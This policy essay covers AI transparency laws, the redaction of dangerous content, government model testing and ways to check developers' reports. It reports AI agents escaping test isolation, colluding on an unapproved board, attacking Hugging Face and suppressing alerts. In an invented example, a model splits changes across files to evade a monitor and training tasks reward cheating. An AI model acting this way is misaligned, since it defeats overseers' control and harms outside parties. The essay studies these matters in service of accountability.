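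xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. It made three claims:

- the law takes its property without compensation, by destroying trade secrets
- the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment
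- the law is too vague to follow

Hattingh doubts the property claim. xAI may well have a valuable method for filtering data, but it could disclose that it filters data without revealing the method. A court weighing the company's losses against the public interest would also consider whether xAI could reasonably have expected secrecy. Hattingh thinks it could not, since AI regulation was only beginning when the company developed its methods. xAI's strongest point is that the law covers past models, which the company can no longer choose not to offer. Hattingh also concedes that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's need.

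The public's interest in training data goes beyond copyright to safety. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against models helping with biological and other weapons. Outsiders can't check whether a developer has removed it if they know nothing about the training data. A high-level summary might not be enough for that check unless California required more detail.

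In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's law on disclosing AI training data while xAI's case against it continues. He criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but that wasn't enough for an injunction. The ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

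xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judges seemed sceptical of its case at the hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and cited recent decisions that upheld other disclosure laws. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

The free-speech claim matters most for other reporting laws. As Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains, xAI wants "strict scrutiny", the hardest test for a government to pass. California wants the most lenient test, and Bernal used one in between. A broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois. Lawyers who support AB 2013 think this is unlikely.

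A ruling on climate reports may be a better guide to what a state can require. On 9 November the same appeals court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. It blocked requirements to report supply-chain emissions and climate-related financial risk, which it thought probably violated the First Amendment, according to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026). By analogy, a state might find it easier to make a developer publish its compute and costs than its risk assessments. The comparison is imperfect because climate-risk reports concern a company's finances while SB 53 concerns mass casualties, and the climate ruling was preliminary.

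SB 53 is better protected against a property claim because it exempts trade secrets. The drawback is that the developer makes the first decision about what counts as a trade secret.

### Publishing all the research

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. Plan A recommends "total research transparency", under which the public would see almost all code, algorithms and experimental results as researchers produced them, and could pay to run experiments on the same models.

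The weights and some of the data would stay inside the data centres. To make them hard to steal, the plan would limit outgoing traffic to about one megabyte a second and copy all of that traffic to a public record. At one byte per parameter, stealing the hypothetical model's roughly 2 trillion parameters would take up the entire connection for about 23 days.

Supporters of public reporting say that outsiders can't know in advance which details will matter. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by someone who evaluates AI companies at METR and had recently helped to produce its Frontier Risk Report, describes an example. For that report, METR had to justify each question by linking it to the risk of misalignment, so it couldn't just ask companies to describe their training in detail. Companies could redact what they had shared, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence.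 When other experts saw more of it, they raised many points that the group had missed.

Publication could also reduce the incentive to race. A company might hesitate to develop a model that reasons in a form people can't read if competitors would immediately get the same design. Rivals would have the expertise and motive to point out one another's dangerous practices.

The AI Futures Project compared this with two more secretive versions and made very rough guesses about how much algorithmic progress would leak under each. Its members say they aren't security experts.

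| Version | What leaves the research site | Estimated leakage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, for anyone to read, and weights for data centres that serve customers | 67% | Secret projects could use the methods |
| Filtered transparency | Approved reports, staff, and weights for the same data centres | 47% | Few people could look for flaws in the safety arguments |
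| Strict secrecy of algorithms | Only weights for those data centres | 14% | Researchers and auditors could not leave or communicate, and outsiders would have to trust the auditors |

If these guesses are roughly right, filtering removes most public scrutiny and still lets almost half the progress leak, mainly through what researchers remember. The plan's supporters prefer full publication because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. Someone who thinks a secret project would be hard to detect could reasonably choose strict secrecy. The plan would limit the danger from secret projects partly by restricting the development of new algorithms, so its case for openness depends on the rest of the agreement working.

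Supporters also admit that companies might avoid research likely to embarrass them if they couldn't hide the results. The METR evaluator accepts that the proposal would nearly wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and erase much of the United States' lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, but thinks anything less than full transparency will make powerful AI harder to trust.

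A compulsory version would also give developers a much stronger property claim than xAI's, because trade-secret law best protects specific information such as code and training methods. A developer can't sensibly start the system alone, since it would give away its methods and receive none in return.

Delayed reporting would be easier to adopt. The hypothetical developer could publish its main training methods in October 2028, a year after release, leaving out anything that would help someone cause harm. Rivals would probably have copied or replaced most of these methods by then, and outside researchers could still check whether the developer's safety arguments had described the training accurately.

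## Withholding dangerous or classified content

Some of what a developer learns during a training project could help someone kill people or shut down a hospital's computers. Much of it is dual-use content, which also helps people do research or protect others. For example, a software flaw that a model finds is useful both to the company that has to repair it and to a thief. Most trade secrets lose their value within a year or two, but a method for making a weapon can stay dangerous for decades, so delaying publication isn't always enough.

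### What could do harm

The most dangerous material is a working method for causing harm. When testers try to get a model to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, the transcripts may include steps that somebody could follow. Hardly any reader needs those steps to judge whether the developer should have gone ahead with the project.

Details of safeguards and security also help attackers, but these details tend to become less dangerous over time because the developer can fix a weakness before describing it.

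Whether to disclose that a model has a dangerous ability is harder to judge. The disclosure contains no instructions, but criminals can learn from it which model is worth stealing or tricking, and other developers can learn that the ability is within reach, as o1 showed for reasoning. Outsiders need this information more than any other to prepare, so a developer should normally publish it, perhaps after a few weeks' delay so that the people most at risk can take precautions.

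The public can learn a good deal from a conclusion without the method behind it. In November 2026, US government investigators reported that they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for attacks, and that the systems' safeguards had failed to prevent this (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). Lawmakers can act on that finding, and customers can ask the companies about it. Publishing the plans would add almost nothing for these readers and might help a terrorist.

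The main drawback of withholding evidence is that outsiders can't check the conclusions drawn from it, and the developer usually decides what to withhold. Some defenders also need the withheld method, since a company can't fix a flaw that nobody will describe to it. Withholding therefore works best when someone independent has read the full text and there is a safe way to send it to the people who need it. American officials had no safe way to share the full text when two papers on bird flu caused alarm in 2011.

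### The bird flu papers

Two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads in people. The natural virus rarely infected people, but it had killed over half of those known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). The experiments showed that H5N1 might be able to cause a pandemic.

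The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel, to review the papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them. In December 2011 all 23 members recommended that the journals leave out the key details and that only researchers with a need to know receive them. The board couldn't force anyone to comply, but the journals and the scientists agreed, as Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths*. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government produce a written plan for sharing the missing parts with responsible scientists who asked for them.

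Nobody found a way to send out the details. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international system for doing so and that no agency was willing to take on the job. American and Dutch rules on exporting sensitive information were another obstacle, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. In February 2012, after a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

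The board met again in March, after both authors had revised their papers and supplied more data. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after he had clarified some points.

The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near future, and that health officials could use the results to watch for dangerous strains. They also feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be withholding information useful to public health. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could help someone misuse the research immediately. They expected the health benefits to take longer because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to spot such a virus before it spread.

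In April, the director of the National Institutes of Health and the health secretary accepted the majority's advice in a statement that the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy reprinted as *NIH Statement* (2012). Both papers were published by the end of June.

The reversal doesn't prove that the board was wrong in December, when it had different papers and less data, or that withholding a method can't work. Even in March the whole board, including the dissenters, wanted a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need for them. But somebody had to invent that system while two journals waited, and a finished paper is almost impossible to keep from spreading.

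The government has since tried to deal with dangerous biology research earlier. A March 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for possible misuse when deciding whether to fund an experiment, and later policies added a higher level of review for the riskiest work. Epstein points out that these policies apply only to government-funded research. An AI developer could likewise decide, before testing starts, who may read the transcripts and whom to warn if testers find something dangerous.

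### The calculation about the atmosphere

During the Second World War, the physicists building the first atomic bomb had to keep secret even the question of whether it could set the atmosphere on fire. Edward Teller had raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that his colleague Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in the calculation and thought the danger wasn't real.

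Teller and two others later wrote a full analysis, which Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates to 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Even with deliberately pessimistic assumptions about nitrogen, the air always lost more energy than it gained, so a reaction was unlikely to keep itself going. In the report, which Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released, they still called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

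The report remained classified until 1973. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work unless the chance of disaster was below three in a million. For 14 years, the public had no official calculation to compare with this frightening number. Even after declassification, a radiation physicist repeated the figure in 1975, and Bethe had to reply that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible".

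The calculation was right, so secrecy did no physical harm here. But outside physicists couldn't check it, and the designers of Castle Bravo, also working in secret, later made a serious mistake about their own bomb. The wartime reason for secrecy was strong, because Germany would have learned what the Americans were building just from hearing of the question. That reason disappeared in August 1945. The government could probably have published the conclusion soon afterwards, but nobody had set a date for reconsidering the secrecy.

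### What government testing adds

Governments can test for dangers that a private company is not equipped to judge. The US government treats information about nuclear weapon design as Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. A developer therefore can't simply write its own test of a model's knowledge of weapon design and publish the results. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on this since 2024. The agency gave the company a list of warning signs that it could share outside classified settings, which Anthropic used to build a filter for nuclear questions.

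The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Its agreements allow testing in classified environments.

White House officials then told CAISI to take down the announcement. In June they asked it to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally.

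President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), moved the most sensitive decisions to security agencies. It required them to develop a classified way to measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

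A developer might not learn how the government rated its model. If it does learn a classified result, it can't include that result in a public risk assessment. Its report could list 20 tests that the model passed and omit the only result that raised concern.

The government finished the detailed rules for this system by early August but did not publish them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose which companies took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because Sam Altman chose to mention it.

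Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued to obtain the rules (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government responded with 132 pages that revealed them only "very partly", according to the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The rules were still unpublished on 13 October, and Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*) could not establish which models they covered or who had access to them.

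Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could train its model on them and an attacker could learn which skills matter most. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the list of models tested or the way officials reach a decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, which already have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money. This would take extra time and money but allow a second opinion without making the tests public.

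Secrecy can also exclude trusted foreign evaluators. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, though the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first. That may be sensible, but British hospitals and banks will face the same attacks.

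### Tiered disclosure

Under tiered disclosure, each group of readers receives the information it needs and can protect. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, did much to shape this idea for frontier AI in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024).

Only governments would receive details of training, such as computation, data, architecture and upcoming runs. Governments, independent experts and other developers would receive test results, incidents, near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities and descriptions of safeguards. An incident report sent to a rival would describe the hazardous use but not how the developer had built the model. Only developers that contributed information would receive any, which would give them a reason to join and prevent others from benefiting without contributing.

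To protect companies' reputations, the proposal would remove names from some reports to rivals and experts, while governments would still see who wrote them. Kolt and colleagues admit that readers may guess a company's identity from the tests it ran. They also found that the categories overlap. For instance, a technique for making a model behave well is both a safeguard and a commercially valuable training method.

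The public receives nothing directly under this plan, so people outside government would need a separate version. The plan also depends on the officials who receive the information. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients that can protect the information, understand it, act on it and remain independent. The NSA is presumably good at protecting secrets. Independence is harder to show when the same official sets a secret standard and applies it, and the White House asked CAISI's new head to resign days after he started in April.

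Parts of the system now exist. Developers send confidential summaries to California and fuller reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The June order also directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to confirm software flaws and distribute fixes.

A clearinghouse of this kind is close to the channel that the bird flu board wanted, but the problem is easier in software. Each flaw has an owner who can fix it, and the details become much less dangerous once users install the fix. Nobody can patch a virus, so access to biological methods has to be limited to a small group of vetted readers for much longer.

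Independent experts seem to have gained the least from the official channels, since most of them still depend on agreements with the developers.

### A procedure for every redaction

Current laws and agreements offer some protection against misleading redactions, but readers need a complete procedure. The procedure proposed here covers redactions of both commercial and dangerous information, because a developer could otherwise redact an awkward fact under whichever category received less scrutiny.

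1. **State the ground.** The developer gives the reason for each redaction (misuse, security, classification, trade secret or personal privacy) and the harm it expects from publication.
2. **Log the passage.** A public list gives the location, length and ground of each redaction, with a replacement sentence that keeps the conclusion.
3. **Keep the original.** The developer stores the full text where nobody can alter it, for at least the five years that California already requires.
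4. **Get an outside certificate.** Someone independent compares the two versions and asks whether the published one makes the project look safer. If it does, the developer has to rewrite it.
5. **Set a review date.** On that date the developer restores the passage or publishes a new reason for withholding it.

The same steps would apply when a developer redacts an outside assessor's report, as OpenAI's current agreements allow it to do. The certifier should come from the review panel or a public body.

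Certifiers also need enough knowledge to judge the risk of misuse. Holtcamp describes a published study of a mouse virus in which the researchers used a technique that might also make smallpox worse. Neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to classified information about the spread of smallpox, so they were badly placed to judge that risk. Redactions meant to prevent misuse therefore need a certifier who has a security clearance or can consult someone who does.

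The procedure need not be slow if few passages qualify. In one survey, NIH researchers checked 3,444 annual research summaries and flagged 2.9 per cent for possible misuse. The share would probably be higher in an AI risk assessment, because assessors look for dangerous abilities.

Suppose the invented developer is preparing its public report for 1 October 2027 and wants to change three sentences in its risk assessment.

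| Original sentence | What the developer proposes | Certifier's decision | Published sentence | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model broke into 6 of 50 practice networks by combining two flaws in a common remote-access program." | Misuse: remove the method | Accepts | "The model broke into 6 of 50 practice networks, using flaws that we have reported to the software's maker." | When the maker issues a repair, or 1 January 2028 if sooner |
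| "The monitor missed 28 of 400 unauthorised changes, 21 of them because the model had split the change between files." | Security: publish "The monitor catches most unauthorised changes" | Refuses, because this hides how often the monitor fails | "The monitor missed 28 of 400 unauthorised changes, most of them for one reason that we are correcting." | 30 December 2027, with the closing report |
| "About 4 per cent of practice tasks rewarded cheating, and most of these came from Supplier A." | Trade secret: remove the whole sentence | Accepts for the supplier's name only | "About 4 per cent of practice tasks rewarded cheating, and most of these came from one supplier." | 1 October 2028 |

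The developer gave the model read-only access to sensitive code in June because the monitor's failure rate was 7 per cent. Readers who knew only that the monitor caught "most" changes couldn't tell whether that decision was cautious enough. A rival might use the supplier's name to buy the same practice tasks, but it couldn't build anything from knowing that 4 per cent of them (800,000 of 20 million) might have taught the model to cheat.

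A classified government test needs a different arrangement, because the developer may never have had the original result. The developer could publish a sentence agreed with the agency, such as "A government body tested the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons in July 2027, and we may not report the result." An inspector outside the testing agency, or one of the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists suggests, could confirm to legislators that the developer's public conclusions don't contradict the secret ones. If the agency forbids that sentence, the developer should at least not write that it knows of no evidence of danger.

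## Checking that the reports are true and acted on

A developer can publish every figure the public asks for, explain each redaction properly, and still get the figures wrong. Outsiders can catch some false figures with arithmetic, but most of the others stay hidden until someone with legal powers demands the records or an accident exposes them.

### Do the figures fit together?

Chips use electricity and cost money for as long as a run lasts, so a developer that falsifies its total FLOP has to falsify several other figures to match. Suppose the invented developer reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP for its main run instead of 7.8 × 10^26, so that the run appears to have stayed below the American threshold.

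| | True figures | False total only | False total and false chip count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 100,000 | 11,600 |
| Days | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Total FLOP | 7.8 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Share of peak speed | 50% | 6% | 50% |
| Electricity | 302 GWh | 302 GWh | 35 GWh |
| Rent at $3 per chip-hour | $648 million | $648 million | $75 million |

The middle version is obviously false, because nobody would rent $648 million worth of chips and leave them 94 per cent idle. The last version is consistent, so a reader who had only the report couldn't find an error in it. But 100,000 chips would draw about 140 megawatts, and 11,600 would draw about 16. The electricity supplier and the owner of the chips would know how many were running, and a satellite image of the site's cooling equipment would give a good indication.

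Smaller lies are much harder to catch. If a cluster of this kind could plausibly run at anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent of its peak speed, any total between about 5.4 × 10^26 and 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP would fit the other figures. So the developer could understate its computation by 30 per cent without anyone noticing.

Company accounts provide another check on spending. The invented project spent about $2.35 billion on computation. If the developer's audited accounts showed only $1.5 billion for all research computing in that period, either one of the figures would be wrong or the developer would have priced the same chips differently in its report and its accounts.

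Outsiders can test a capability claim once the model is released. In April 2025 Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high ranking on a public leaderboard where people vote between chatbots' answers. Researchers noticed that Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked far lower when it was added later. A claim that a model performs surprisingly well for the computation used to train it is harder to judge, since the developer may have found a better method or trained the model on a larger model's answers.

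None of this arithmetic can check what a developer reports about its safeguards. The invented developer said that its monitor missed 28 of 400 unauthorised changes, and no outside record would show whether the true number was 128.

### Checks that need legal powers

An inspector could settle the question about the invented run fairly quickly by comparing the rental invoice with the log of which jobs ran on which chips. To check the monitor, the inspector could draw cases at random from the stored transcripts instead of accepting the 400 that the developer picked.

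The European Commission can demand documents from a developer, test the model itself and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. American states have weaker powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. From 2028, compulsory audits will fill part of this gap in Illinois.

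The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, is a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Early choices, such as how detailed a framework has to be and how officials sort urgent incident reports from routine ones, will affect how the state manages AI risks for years. The guide concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. The second point is a real worry because the Hugging Face break-in hardly fits the law's definition of an incident. One contributor has since moved to the state office that receives the reports, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI, so some of the people who wrote the advice now have an interest in how the state applies it.

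Eight days later, Newsom released recommendations from his own group of experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the power to order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. These measures would let officials act on a bad report, but they are still proposals.

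Employees can check a report most easily, because they know what it has left out. Under SB 53, some of them can sue an employer that retaliates (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who notices a false figure but doesn't manage safety risks may therefore have no protection under this law. Outside evaluators are in a similar position, since Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out that they work under contract to the companies they assess (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

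Penalties have to be large enough to deter violations. The invented cluster costs $300,000 an hour, so SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation equals the cost of running it for a little over three hours. A manager would save money by paying the fine instead of halting the run for a day to correct a report. The penalty would work better as a share of the project's cost, which is another reason to require a budget.

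### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

OpenAI had warned the public about the general danger long before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published in February, treated that model as "High" for cyber risk as a precaution. But the company's framework required safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level. Readers could therefore learn much more about how customers might misuse a model than about what it might do to outsiders during a test.

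The attack lasted about two and a half days. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that its system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. In its report of 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR's report, published the same day, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, while Hugging Face thought they wanted the answers.

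KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored the agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

| Subject | What readers had before July | What came out later | What a better report would have contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models under test | Ratings for released models | OpenAI tested experimental versions without the safeguards that customers' versions have | The abilities of the versions under test, and which safeguards staff had removed |
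| Containment | According to the state, assurances of strict control | Agents got out and attacked another company | How many agents ran at once, what they could reach, and the results of attempts to break out |
| Monitoring | According to the state, assurances of constant oversight | By the state's account, OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face | The share of runs that someone monitored, and how long staff took to respond to an alert |

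OpenAI could not have reported escapes it hadn't noticed, but it could have reported how little it was monitoring its agents. Two employees had reportedly warned executives about this months earlier. A published sentence such as "we do not monitor these agents continuously" would probably have led reporters and officials to ask questions before the test, and it might have embarrassed managers into fixing the problem first. Nobody outside the company could have stopped the test, though. A detailed description of the weak points should have gone only to reviewers.

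Reports written after an incident also need careful reading. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's would have been misled.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. In September another model in training got limited internet access, and in early October, according to the state, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A developer should publish a list of the fixes it has promised, with dates, and mark each one as open until someone independent has tested it. GAO does something similar with its recommendations to federal agencies, and reports that agencies carry out roughly three-quarters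 of them within four years.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

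California makes two claims against OpenAI. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had already escaped. The second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by a community. This claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of testing in this way, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

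The complaint's first page does not list SB 53 among the statutes. Bonta probably found it easier to use general laws that courts have interpreted for decades than a new law with a narrow definition of an incident.

The state says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 such incidents publicly. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI may have published only the incidents that affected outsiders, or only those it had finished investigating, but readers can't tell. A reporting rule should therefore define an incident in advance and require developers to report the total number, even when they redact the details.

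Under subpoena, OpenAI disclosed a number that it had not disclosed voluntarily, but apparently little else. The state complains that the company answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. It pointed to the technical report it had published, the independent report it had commissioned and the organisations it had notified, and said it would continue to cooperate. The first point has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. But it would be a poor defence if OpenAI had misled the public about its own testing.

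The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up profits from the alleged practices. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

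No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, from 22 November, reports no new developments in the case.

### False statements to customers and investors

Other states have used consumer-protection law against OpenAI, mostly over how it markets ChatGPT. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts, alleging that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026).

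Under these laws, a state can sue a developer that makes a false claim about a training project, but not one that publishes nothing about its training. If lawsuits punish only the companies that publish, lawyers will advise their clients to publish less. Requiring reports with fixed contents prevents companies from doing this.

Investors have a stronger claim when a company sells shares, because they can sue over a false prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive. The SEC can also act on its own. In 2024 it fined two small investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, a false claim about its safeguards could lead to a similar case if the truth would have mattered to investors. An accident that stopped training for weeks would probably matter enough, but a missed deadline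 for a safety test might not.

### Grading the promises

SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, so the law's strength depends on how that framework is worded. In December 2025 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores comes with a supporting quotation and a reason, so readers can check it.

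Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, which suggests that companies could do much better by copying each other's practices.

| Area | Median score | Best score from combining all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
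| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

All twelve scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero for internal audit. They often used phrases such as "may consider" instead of saying whether the company would stop.

The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague document could score lower than a careless one. The benchmark also came partly from SaferAI's own earlier work. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Some companies, including Anthropic, have since rewritten their frameworks.

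In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its framework seemed to require at the "High" level for cyber risk. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. An attorney general will struggle to prove a violation if a company can decide what its framework means after releasing a model.

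### Late and missing reports

It is much easier to check whether a report exists. Developers have missed this test several times, usually with an explanation:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It said that the first release was experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier.
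- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. In the meantime an adviser said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had no results to look at.

Google's and OpenAI's explanations both depended on a label the company had chosen itself. Customers were using Gemini 2.5 Pro despite its "experimental" label. SB 53 has since removed much of this discretion, because its duties don't depend on such labels. A company can still publish a thin report on time, which is harder to notice than a missing one.

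### Does disclosure change what companies do?

The best-studied precedent is the Toxics Release Inventory, an American register of pollution. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories with at least ten full-time employees have to report each year how much of each listed chemical they released into the air, water and land. A factory has to report a chemical if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it that year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. The law did not require anyone to pollute less. The Environmental Protection Agency published the figures for each factory, so neighbours and journalists could compare them.

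Reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and the end of the 1990s, and there is some evidence that publication contributed. James Hamilton found that listed companies named in the first data, in 1989, lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day it was published. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

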